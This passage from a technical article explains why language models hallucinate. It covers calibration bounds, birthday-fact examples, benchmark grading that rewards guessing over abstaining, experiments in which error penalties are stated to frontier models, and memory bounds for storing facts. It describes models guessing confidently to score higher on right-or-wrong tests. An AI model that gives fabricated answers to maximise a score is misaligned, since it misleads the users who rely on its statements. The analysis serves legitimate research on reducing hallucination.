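5. The rest of $g(B)$ falls on errors, which gives $g(B \cap E) \ge 2D(B \cap V) - \gamma - |V|/|E|$. Adding step 1 proves the theorem.

Steps 2 to 4 contain the main idea. If the data often contain valid statements that each have a low probability under the model, a calibrated model must generate low-probability statements equally often. Far more of the low-probability statements are false than true, and the model cannot favour the true ones without raising their probability above the threshold.

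Step 3 weakens the bound only if $g(A) > p(A)$, which means the model is overconfident and generates its high-probability statements too often. If it generates them too rarely, $g(B)$ exceeds $p(B)$, and the same steps give a bound with $\gamma$ added instead of subtracted. Therefore, only overconfidence can bring the hallucination rate below $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - |V|/|E|$.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model's architecture, how it was trained, randomness in the world or patterns in the facts. These all enter through the misclassification rate. The theorem also implies that a model with a hallucination rate of 1% and a calibration gap of 1% on birthdays yields a classifier that is wrong at most 1.3% of the time.

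The bound can be positive only if errors outnumber valid statements, because $|V|/|E|$ is 1 when there are equal numbers of each. Kalai and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if nonsensical output counts as an error but never appears in the test.

### Adding prompts

People usually ask a model something. Let $c$ be a prompt, which occurs with probability $\mu(c)$, and let $r$ be a response. Each prompt has its own valid responses $V_c$ and errors $E_c$, and the hallucination rate becomes

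$$\mathrm{err} = \sum_c \mu(c) \sum_{r \in E_c} g(r \mid c)$$

Half of the test now consists of prompts with valid responses drawn from $p$, and the other half of prompts with random errors from $E_c$. The classifier accepts a response if $g(r \mid c) > 1/\min_c|E_c|$. The same five steps give

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \gamma$$

The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. If abstention counts as valid, a single yes-or-no question among the prompts has two valid responses and only one error, which makes the fraction at least 2 and the bound useless. This is easy to avoid by applying the theorem to each kind of question separately.

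A harder assumption to satisfy is that the training data consist of valid exchanges whose prompts follow the same distribution as users' prompts. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. For example, they suggest in their 2025 preprint that some models may get wrong whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead because the question may be rare in the training data.

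### Arbitrary facts and "I don't know"

The bound is only informative if the misclassification rate is high, and we can often use learning theory to show when it must be. One standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a family of possible rules, which is the size of the largest set of examples for which every combination of labels fits at least one rule. If we ask whether each of $N$ people was born on 3 March, any combination of yeses and noes is possible, so the dimension is at least $N$, and knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others. Horokh and Rizzo contrast this with grammar, whose rules can be described much more succinctly.

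Kalai and colleagues work out the birthday case in full. Each prompt $c$ has a set of possible answers, such as the 365 dates. The correct answer is a uniformly random member of this set, independent of the answers to other prompts. The training data give the correct answer with some probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise say "I don't know". The singleton rate $\hat M$ is now the number of prompts that the data answer exactly once, ignoring abstentions, divided by the number $n$ of training examples. For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

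$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \hat M - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln n}{\sqrt n} - \gamma$$

Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement. Like Kalai and Vempala's proof, it starts by treating the model as fixed and the answers missing from its training data as not yet determined. Suppose the classifier accepts 73 of the 365 dates for an unseen person, or one in five. It rejects the correct date with probability 4/5 and, on average, accepts a random wrong date with probability 1/5. These two probabilities add up to 1 however many dates it accepts, so its average error rate on unseen people is exactly 1/2. On average, therefore, twice the misclassification rate is at least the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

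With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is about $0.08 - \gamma$ for a million training examples and $0.18 - \gamma$ for a hundred million. Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative even for a perfectly calibrated model.

This bound considerably improves on Kalai and Vempala's for facts like birthdays. Their sparsity term was 0.82 at the same level of confidence, while the corresponding term here is 2/364, or 0.0055. The difference comes from assuming that answers are independent, which lets the proof use Hoeffding's inequality instead of Markov's. Hoeffding's puts a much stronger limit on how far a sum of many small independent quantities strays from its average. However, the sampling term is larger, at 0.118 instead of 0.006 for a million examples.

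A matching result shows that no much higher lower bound is possible. Some efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model that, with probability at least 99%, satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\le\; \hat M - \frac{\hat M}{\max_c|E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt n}$$

For a hundred million examples, this is 0.201. The algorithm memorizes every answer in its data. For a question with no answer in the data, it abstains with probability $1 - \alpha_c$ and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random, which requires $\alpha_c$ to be known in advance. Its calibration gap is zero at every threshold, not only the one in the theorem, so requiring calibration at every threshold wouldn't force the model to hallucinate more.

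This learner also shows why putting abstentions in the training data doesn't solve the problem. If the data contain answers to half of the questions about obscure people and abstentions for the rest, a calibrated model will abstain half the time on people it knows nothing about and invent a date the other half. The model copies the rate of abstention in the data, but the abstentions there don't depend on what this learner has seen.

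### Models too poor for the task

A classifier can also fail because no model of its type can classify accurately. Let $\mathcal G$ be the set of classifiers obtained from a family of language models by varying the model's parameters and the threshold, and let $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ be the lowest misclassification rate among them. Then $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \ge \mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$, and every model in the family, however much data it is trained on, has an error rate of at least $2\,\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ minus the same two terms as before.

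When each prompt has exactly one valid response and at least $C$ possible ones, as in a multiple-choice exam without the option to abstain, the bound no longer depends on calibration:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$$

If the threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the classifier accepts each response with probability $g(r \mid c)$. It therefore rejects the correct response with probability $\mathrm{err}$ and accepts a random wrong one with probability at most $\mathrm{err}/(C-1)$. Averaging the two gives an expected misclassification rate of at most $\mathrm{err} \cdot C/(2(C-1))$. At least one threshold does no worse than this average, and rearranging gives the bound. Calibration is irrelevant because there is only one correct response, so any probability the model doesn't assign to it goes to errors.

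Kalai and colleagues apply this to trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. The two prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it has to treat both prompts identically. If it outputs "her mind" with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ after the "She" prompt and $q$ after the "He" prompt, which averages 1/2 for any $q$. The theorem gives the same number, with $C = 2$ and $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G) = 1/2$. A model that uses more of the preceding words can get both right, but the data such counting models need grows exponentially with the number of words they use.

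A more recent example is counting letters. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and each time it answered 2 or 3. Language models receive text as tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found one D. If the two models had similar training data, the failure came from the model rather than the data. A better model would not help with a birthday that isn't in the training data.

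The constants in these theorems didn't change between the preprint and the version in *Nature*, but the numbering did:

| Result | *Nature*, April 2026 | Preprint, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound without prompts | Theorem 1 | Corollary 1 |
| Bound with prompts | Theorem 2 | Theorem 1 |
| Arbitrary facts | Theorem 3 | Theorem 2 |
| Multiple choice | Theorem 4 | Theorem 3 |
| Trigram models | Corollary 1 | Corollary 2 |

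### Why training should close the calibration gap

Outside the multiple-choice case, everything depends on $\gamma$ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be, because a model with a large gap would be easy to improve. Multiply the probability of every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$, leave the others alone, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The new model $g_s$ has the loss

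$$L(g_s) = L(g) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 + (s-1)\,g(A)\big)$$

The second term appears because a fraction $p(A)$ of the data has become $s$ times as probable, and the last term comes from the rescaling. At $s = 1$ the derivative is $g(A) - p(A)$, and its absolute value is $\gamma$. Unless the gap is zero, a small change in $s$ in the right direction lowers the loss.

For instance, suppose statements in $A$ make up 80% of a model's output but only 60% of the data. The best factor is $s = 0.375$, which brings 80% down to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.105 (in natural logarithms). If the model's share is 55% and the data's is 50%, the possible gain is only 0.005 per document, a tiny part of the total loss for a long text. Only quite thorough training removes gaps of that size. This also explains how Kalai and Vempala's "yay" model could have a fairly low loss and terrible calibration. The model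 was nowhere near a local minimum, since a single adjustment would have fixed its calibration.

The argument applies to models that are "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling", and it isn't obvious that real models are. The adjustment changes the probabilities of complete texts, but a language model produces text one token at a time, so it would have to alter the probability of the first token according to how likely the finished text is to be in $A$.

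Kalai and colleagues also suggest measuring the gap by comparing the share of training samples above the threshold with the share of generated texts above it. As with Miao and Kearns's estimate of miscalibration, this only works with samples the model hasn't trained on.

### Are real models calibrated?

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare GPT-4's probabilities for the answers A, B, C and D to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two agreed closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. But the theorem's setting requires errors to outnumber valid responses by a large factor, and these questions have only four possible answers. Multiple-choice questions also avoid the problem that a model can word one fact in many ways.

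In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration over meanings. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The share of responses in the largest group was the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is correct 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

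Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, the small ones about as well as the large ones. These results cover only the most common answer to each question, so they don't measure $\gamma$ directly. They are still much closer to what the theorem requires than the GPT-4 plots are, because the questions have a very large range of possible answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation that extends the rescaling argument and addresses its weak point. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when its loss can't be lowered by adjustments based on its confidence, such as making every wording of an answer less likely whenever the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. They then assume that pretraining finds all such improvements that are easy to learn. They also show that the adjustments are simple to carry out token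 by token if the model can predict, before and during its response, how likely it is to end up giving its most common answer. It doesn't have to predict which answer is correct. They prove the equivalence in full, but acknowledge that the rest of the argument has only partial theoretical support.

According to Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation, calibration should fail when a model can't predict its answer in advance. They found this in base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. These models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the responses was lower than its accuracy. In a separate test on one family of models, those that could most easily learn to predict their own distribution of answers were also the best calibrated. The theory doesn't cover questions unlike the pretraining data, and Nakkiran and colleagues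 expect that models may be miscalibrated on questions about common misconceptions.

Long texts are a more serious problem for the premise. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's average loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average loss on text it generates itself. The two are equal in a calibrated model. Base models with up to 72 billion parameters continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens, and their entropy rose further above the loss as the text got longer. For articles and stories, a model ten times as large had a calibration error only about 11% smaller. The error fell faster with size for programs.

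Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simplified model in which generation goes wrong whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in training. The probability of this is again the singleton rate. If word frequencies follow the distribution typical of human text, that rate falls very slowly as the training data grow.

This result counts against the idea that training removes every simple miscalibration. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already proved that adjusting a single parameter can both correct a model's entropy and lower its loss. Cao and colleagues point out that the adjustment is intractable because it requires a sum over all possible texts. So a model can be far from calibrated even when adjusting one parameter would fix it, if that adjustment is too hard to carry out one token at a time.

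But the drift doesn't help a model avoid hallucination. Entropy above the loss means the model generates improbable text too often, so $g(A)$ is smaller than $p(A)$ for at least some thresholds. If $g(A)$ is also smaller at the threshold $1/|E|$, which the entropy measurements don't show, the signed version of the proof raises the lower bound.

Post-training tends to push models the other way. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy and raises the loss on human text, and that the entropy of the largest models ended up below their loss. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, though this depended on the kind of training. A version of the base model Mistral-7B fine-tuned on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained with direct preference optimization,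 which uses pairs of better and worse responses, did not.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern and attributes part of it to the conversation format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

Developers can reverse some of the miscalibration that follows preference optimization. In one comparison in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.195 to 0.024. Training on the calibration objective alone reduced the gap to almost zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than random guessing.

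The theorem guarantees little or nothing about a model that has lost its calibration, but the model may hallucinate as much as before. Suppose the hedging model always gave one arbitrary date for each missing person, instead of spreading its probability over 365 dates. Its calibration gap would rise from zero to about 0.37 and the lower bound would drop below zero, but its hallucination rate would still be 0.37.

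## Can a model avoid the bounds by saying "I don't know"?

If the model that invents a date for each of the 368 missing people responded "I don't know" instead, its calibration gap would stay at about 0.37, but its hallucination rate would fall to zero. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which pretraining pushes towards calibration. They support this with an even simpler model, made up of a database of questions and answers plus a calculator. It can answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "What is 3 + 8?", and it never errs because it responds "I don't know" to everything else.

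### What the error-free model gives up

Setting the error rate to zero in the bound with prompts gives the calibration gap that such a model must have:

$$\gamma \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}$$

Suppose people ask about each of the 1,000 birthdays equally often, and the training data always give the date. A database built from the corpus returns the 632 dates it contains and abstains on the rest. It gives each of these responses with probability 1, so all of its output lies above the classifier's threshold of 1/364, while only 63.2% of the data does. The gap is 0.368, and the bound requires at least 0.36.

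Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence. In the *Nature* version, they write that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated", meaning calibrated to the training text. A model can lose this calibration and still accurately estimate whether its answer is right, which it must do to abstain at the right times.

Abstaining also reduces coverage, the share of questions that the model answers. The birthday database answers 63% of questions. The calculator can add numbers that never appear together in any corpus, so avoiding error doesn't always mean repeating the training data. Das and Srivastava's result doesn't apply to sums because arithmetic follows a rule. But a chatbot that could only look up a fixed list of facts and do arithmetic would abstain on nearly everything people ask.

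The person who built the database decided in advance which questions it would answer, so the example doesn't show that a broadly useful model can be error-free. A general model has to decide whether to answer each new question. It may be unable to distinguish the facts it has seen from those it hasn't, and for some sets of questions no program can always decide correctly when to answer.

Many questions also fall between certain knowledge and total ignorance. For example, a model might face 10,000 questions on which its probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and estimate that probability perfectly. If it answers only when the probability is above 0.75, it answers 2,500 questions and gets about 312 wrong. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, it answers 1,000 and gets about 50 wrong. To guarantee no errors, it would have to stop answering. Errors are even harder to avoid in long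 responses. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

### Why a test-taker should guess

Post-training could still teach models to abstain far more often than they do now. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because they judge their models mainly by tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining.

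Their formal result covers any question where the grader scores every response 0 or 1, all abstentions score 0, and at least one other response scores 1. The test-taker may be unsure which responses score 1, and its beliefs can be any probability distribution over the possible graders. Let $R$ be the finite set of plausible responses that aren't abstentions.

1. Some response in $R$ scores 1 whichever grader is the true one, so the probability that at least one of them scores 1 is 1.
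2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence $\sum_{r \in R}\Pr[r \text{ scores } 1] \ge 1$.
3. At least one response must therefore have a probability of $1/|R|$ or more of scoring 1.
4. That probability is its expected score, which is greater than the 0 for abstaining.

So abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes. For the 368 missing birthdays, random guessing would earn about one extra mark on average and produce about 367 false statements. The proof assumes that at least one of the plausible responses is correct.

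Results from OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how counting only correct answers can reward guessing. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describes an ideal model as one that doesn't attempt questions it isn't confident about. But developers often report only the share of correct answers. By that measure o4-mini did better, with 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. It also answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% incorrectly and declined to answer 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

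### A price for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-t/(1-t)$, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A test-taker whose answer is right with probability $q$ expects

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

from answering. This is positive exactly when $q > t$, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points. With 80% confidence the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it pays to answer. At 70% it is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it pays to abstain, and at exactly 75% the two come out even. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and $t$ for an abstention creates the same incentive, because it only shifts and rescales the scores.

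With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer ($t = 0.5$), GPT-5-mini's original SimpleQA answers would have scored about −0.05 per question and o4-mini's about −0.56. A model that abstained on every question would have scored higher, at 0.

Penalties for errors are an old idea in human exams and machine learning. Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. If the test doesn't include the penalty, a cautious model can score lower than a reckless one simply because it answered as if the penalty were different.

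### Ten benchmarks

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But even its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains some hallucinations.

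The survey covers the tests that get the most attention rather than a random sample. The researchers acknowledge that HELM, a large collection of evaluations behind one of the leaderboards, also contains tests on which "I don't know" can be correct. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that deducts a point for each error, so at least one major developer already publishes such a measure.

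### The experiment on four frontier models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucinations. The method was a consistency check in which a model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They ran the test on the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

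They first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then with the rule stated for thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints the scores obtained without the check at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. In the table, arrows run from the score without the check to the score with it.

| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 3, no check | Rule stated, penalty 9, no check |
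|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The first two columns also show the error rates, because the models' answers are the same in both and only the scoring differs. The check reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered plain accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every threshold.

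This doesn't isolate the effect of stating the rule. In the second column, deducting a point for errors made the check worthwhile even though the models weren't told about the deduction. At a stated penalty of zero, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers also replaced the check with a procedure in which the model chose the better of its two answers. So the change from a loss in the first column to a gain in the third reflects both a new procedure and a new instruction.

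Stating the rule helped the models without the check, raising their scores at a penalty of 1 by 0.03 to 0.20. At a penalty of 9, their original answers would have scored roughly −1.8, −3.5, −3.7 and −2.3, in the table's order, so they became more cautious. But all four still scored below zero at both higher penalties and would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence.

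### Do benchmarks keep hallucination going?

The proof shows what an ideal test-taker would do. The claim that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist is about developers, so it requires evidence that they choose models and training methods by accuracy, that this makes models guess more, and that different scoring would have led to fewer hallucinations. The survey and the experiment make this explanation plausible, but neither includes direct observations of developers' choices.

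Some facts fit poorly with the argument that right-or-wrong benchmarks sustain hallucination. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, while these benchmarks dominated, so the benchmarks may have slowed progress but evidently didn't prevent it.

Moon's tests on open models point to preference optimization as another possible source of overconfidence. In four model families, average confidence in multiple-choice answers rose by about 9 percentage points relative to accuracy during this stage. But the models' scores under a stated penalty also improved, so this overconfidence didn't directly lead to worse decisions about when to answer.

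There is better evidence that rewards during training affect abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports one step in the argument, that changing the score used in training changes how often a model guesses. It doesn't show whether changing public leaderboards would lead developers to change their training.

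### Telling a model the penalty

An open rubric measures caution properly only if models can act on the stated threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models the penalty for errors on mathematics, medical and science questions. The largest penalty, 100 points, makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also varied a stated penalty, and asked models for their confidence. According to Moon's review of this work, stated penalties had only a partial effect on abstention in the first study and almost none in the second. In the second study, applying the threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence gave better results than letting the models decide whether to answer.

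The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on 1,000 four-option questions, with instructions to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of them at a threshold of 10%, even though a random guess is right 25% of the time. With the same prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% until the threshold reached 80%. Moon also notes that models in *I-CALM* (2026) responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, although either incentive can discourage the same guesses.

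Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, all 12 scored below a model that always abstains. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and without it, models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. One model contradicted itself on 40% of the questions, for example by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. No fixed set of beliefs could justify these contradictions, although stating a threshold might itself alter a model's confidence.

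So a high abstention rate can be just a response to the words "I abstain". Moon's models are much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, where abstention rose with the threshold in all but one comparison. Moon's results are still a reason to test a model at several thresholds before concluding that it is cautious at one.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train a model to state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. The penalty rule leads to a suitable reward. Suppose a model gives an answer with stated confidence $\hat q$, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each threshold below $\hat q$, count the answer and award $y$. For each threshold above it, treat the response as an abstention and award $t$. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

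$$\int_0^{\hat q} y\,dt + \int_{\hat q}^1 t\,dt = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + y - (y-\hat q)^2\Big)$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is highest at $\hat q = q$, where it equals $(1+q^2)/2$. This value increases with $q$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. Under right-or-wrong grading, the stated confidence does not affect the reward.

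Under this reward, a model can still produce a false birthday if it states a confidence of about 1/365. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about the calibration score in Humanity's Last Exam, on which a model could do perfectly by giving only wrong answers with 0% confidence. They add that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so withholding the answer may be better. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards for stated confidence. For two small models, it also records abstentions separately from replies that call the question unanswerable.

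Moon tried fine-tuning on target confidences instead of training with a reward. On OLMo 3 7B, two of three training runs produced a model that gave a confidence of 29% for almost every answer. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where applying a threshold of 0.75 to the stated confidence gave a score of 0.07, compared with −0.05 when the original model decided whether to answer.

A third approach leaves the model unchanged and asks it, in a separate conversation, whether its answer is correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the responses into probabilities, then applied the threshold outside the model. At $t = 0.5$, the model answered 46% of questions with this method, compared with 7% under the "I abstain" instruction, and scored higher. But when Moon based the conversion on one set of trivia questions and tested the method on another with less popular subjects, it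 scored worse at $t = 0.75$ than always abstaining.

Training a model to decide when to abstain also gave fragile results. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The resulting model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it had not been trained on. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

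## Do errors remain when every fact has been seen in training?

The bounds based on the singleton rate all come from gaps in the training data, like the 368 people missing from the birthday corpus. If every date appeared several times, the singleton rate and the missing mass would both be zero, and those bounds would allow a model that never errs. But a model also needs room to store the dates. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li work out how much memory a model needs to tell the arbitrary facts it has seen from plausible falsehoods, and which errors it makes when it has less.

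In a closed-world setting, the training data contain every fact, and the model should reject everything else. The model may reject any number of statements, so errors can't come from missing data or from pressure to answer.

### Filters that accept too much

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since 1970, when Burton Bloom described a way to check whether an item is on a long list without storing the list. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions, fixed rules that turn any text into a random-looking number, assign each item a few positions in the row. A program stores an item by setting the bits at its positions to 1, and later accepts any item whose bits are all 1. The filter never rejects a stored item, but it sometimes accepts a new one because other items have set all of its bits. With 10 bits of memory per stored item and seven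 hash functions, it accepts about 0.8% of new items.

Guo and Li treat a language model's knowledge of arbitrary facts as a filter. The facts $V$ are a random subset of all plausible statements, and the rest are the errors $E$. Training stores information about $V$ in the model's weights, and the model evaluates a statement using only those weights. Its memory is the amount of information the weights carry about $V$, which may be far less than their file size.

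A short counting argument shows how much memory a filter needs. Suppose it accepts every fact and a fraction $q$ of the falsehoods, and has $B$ bits of memory in total, so that it can be in $2^B$ different states. In any one state, it accepts a fraction of about $q$ of all plausible statements, provided that facts are much rarer than that. A random set of $|V|$ facts falls entirely within this fraction with probability about $q^{|V|}$. Every possible set of facts needs at least one state that fits it, so $2^B q^{|V|}$ must be at least 1, which gives

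$$\frac{B}{|V|} \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

Larry Carter and colleagues published this bound in 1978. A filter that accepts only one falsehood in 1,024 needs at least 10 bits per fact. A Bloom filter needs about 14.4, but other designs get closer to the limit. Guo and Li describe one that uses arithmetic with 1,024 values. A hash function gives every statement a random list of coefficients. Each fact becomes an equation in which its coefficients, multiplied by the same list of unknowns, must add up to zero. If there is one more unknown than there are facts, the equations always have a solution other than all zeros. Storing the solution takes 10 bits per unknown, and a falsehood satisfies its own equation with probability 1/1,024. The design is too slow to be practical, but it shows that the bound can't be improved.

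### The memory theorem

A model can also give each statement a score between 0 and 1, such as its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Let $\mu_V$ be the distribution of scores over the facts and $\mu_E$ the distribution over the falsehoods. The more these differ, the better the model separates the two groups. The right measure of the difference turns out to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

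$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is how many bits of evidence a draw from $P$ provides, on average, that it did not come from $Q$. If $P$ always produces "accept" and $Q$ produces it one time in eight, each draw from $P$ provides $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If $P$ sometimes produces a result that $Q$ never does, the divergence is infinite.

Guo and Li allow almost any measure of error on facts and on falsehoods, and set a limit on the average of each. They prove that the model's memory must satisfy

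$$\frac{B}{|V|} \;\ge\; \min_{\mu_V,\,\mu_E} \mathrm{KL}(\mu_V\|\mu_E)$$

where the minimum is over all pairs of score distributions that stay within the two limits. The bound holds in the limit where facts become numerous but make up a vanishing share of the plausible statements, and some model attains it.

The divergence can be explained with a long list of random scoring rules, each of which draws every statement's score independently from $\mu_E$. Each rule has a probability of about $2^{-|V|\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_V\|\mu_E)}$ of giving the facts scores that look like draws from $\mu_V$, so one has to search about $2^{|V|\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_V\|\mu_E)}$ rules to find one that does. Storing its position in the list takes $|V|\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_V\|\mu_E)$ bits. The falsehoods take up no memory, because every rule already draws their scores from $\mu_E$.

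Guo and Li also prove that if only one pair of distributions reaches the minimum, every model that uses its memory optimally must have score distributions close to that pair. The theorem therefore gives the type of error as well as the amount.

### Why some falsehoods score as high as facts

Suppose the model's objective is log loss, so a fact with score $x$ has loss $-\ln x$ and a falsehood with score $x$ has loss $-\ln(1-x)$. Guo and Li find the optimal scores as follows.

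1. Hold $\mu_E$ fixed and put a price $\lambda$ on the facts' loss. The $\mu_V$ that minimizes the divergence plus the priced loss is a reweighted copy of $\mu_E$, with the probability of each score $x$ multiplied by $x^\lambda$ and the total rescaled to 1.
2. Put a price $\kappa$ on the falsehoods' loss. Every score that falsehoods receive must then minimize $h(x) = -x^\lambda/C - \kappa\ln(1-x)$, where $C$ is the average of $x^\lambda$ over the falsehoods.
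3. If $\lambda$ were 1 or less, $h$ would have a single lowest point. All statements would get the same score, and the model would make no use of its memory.
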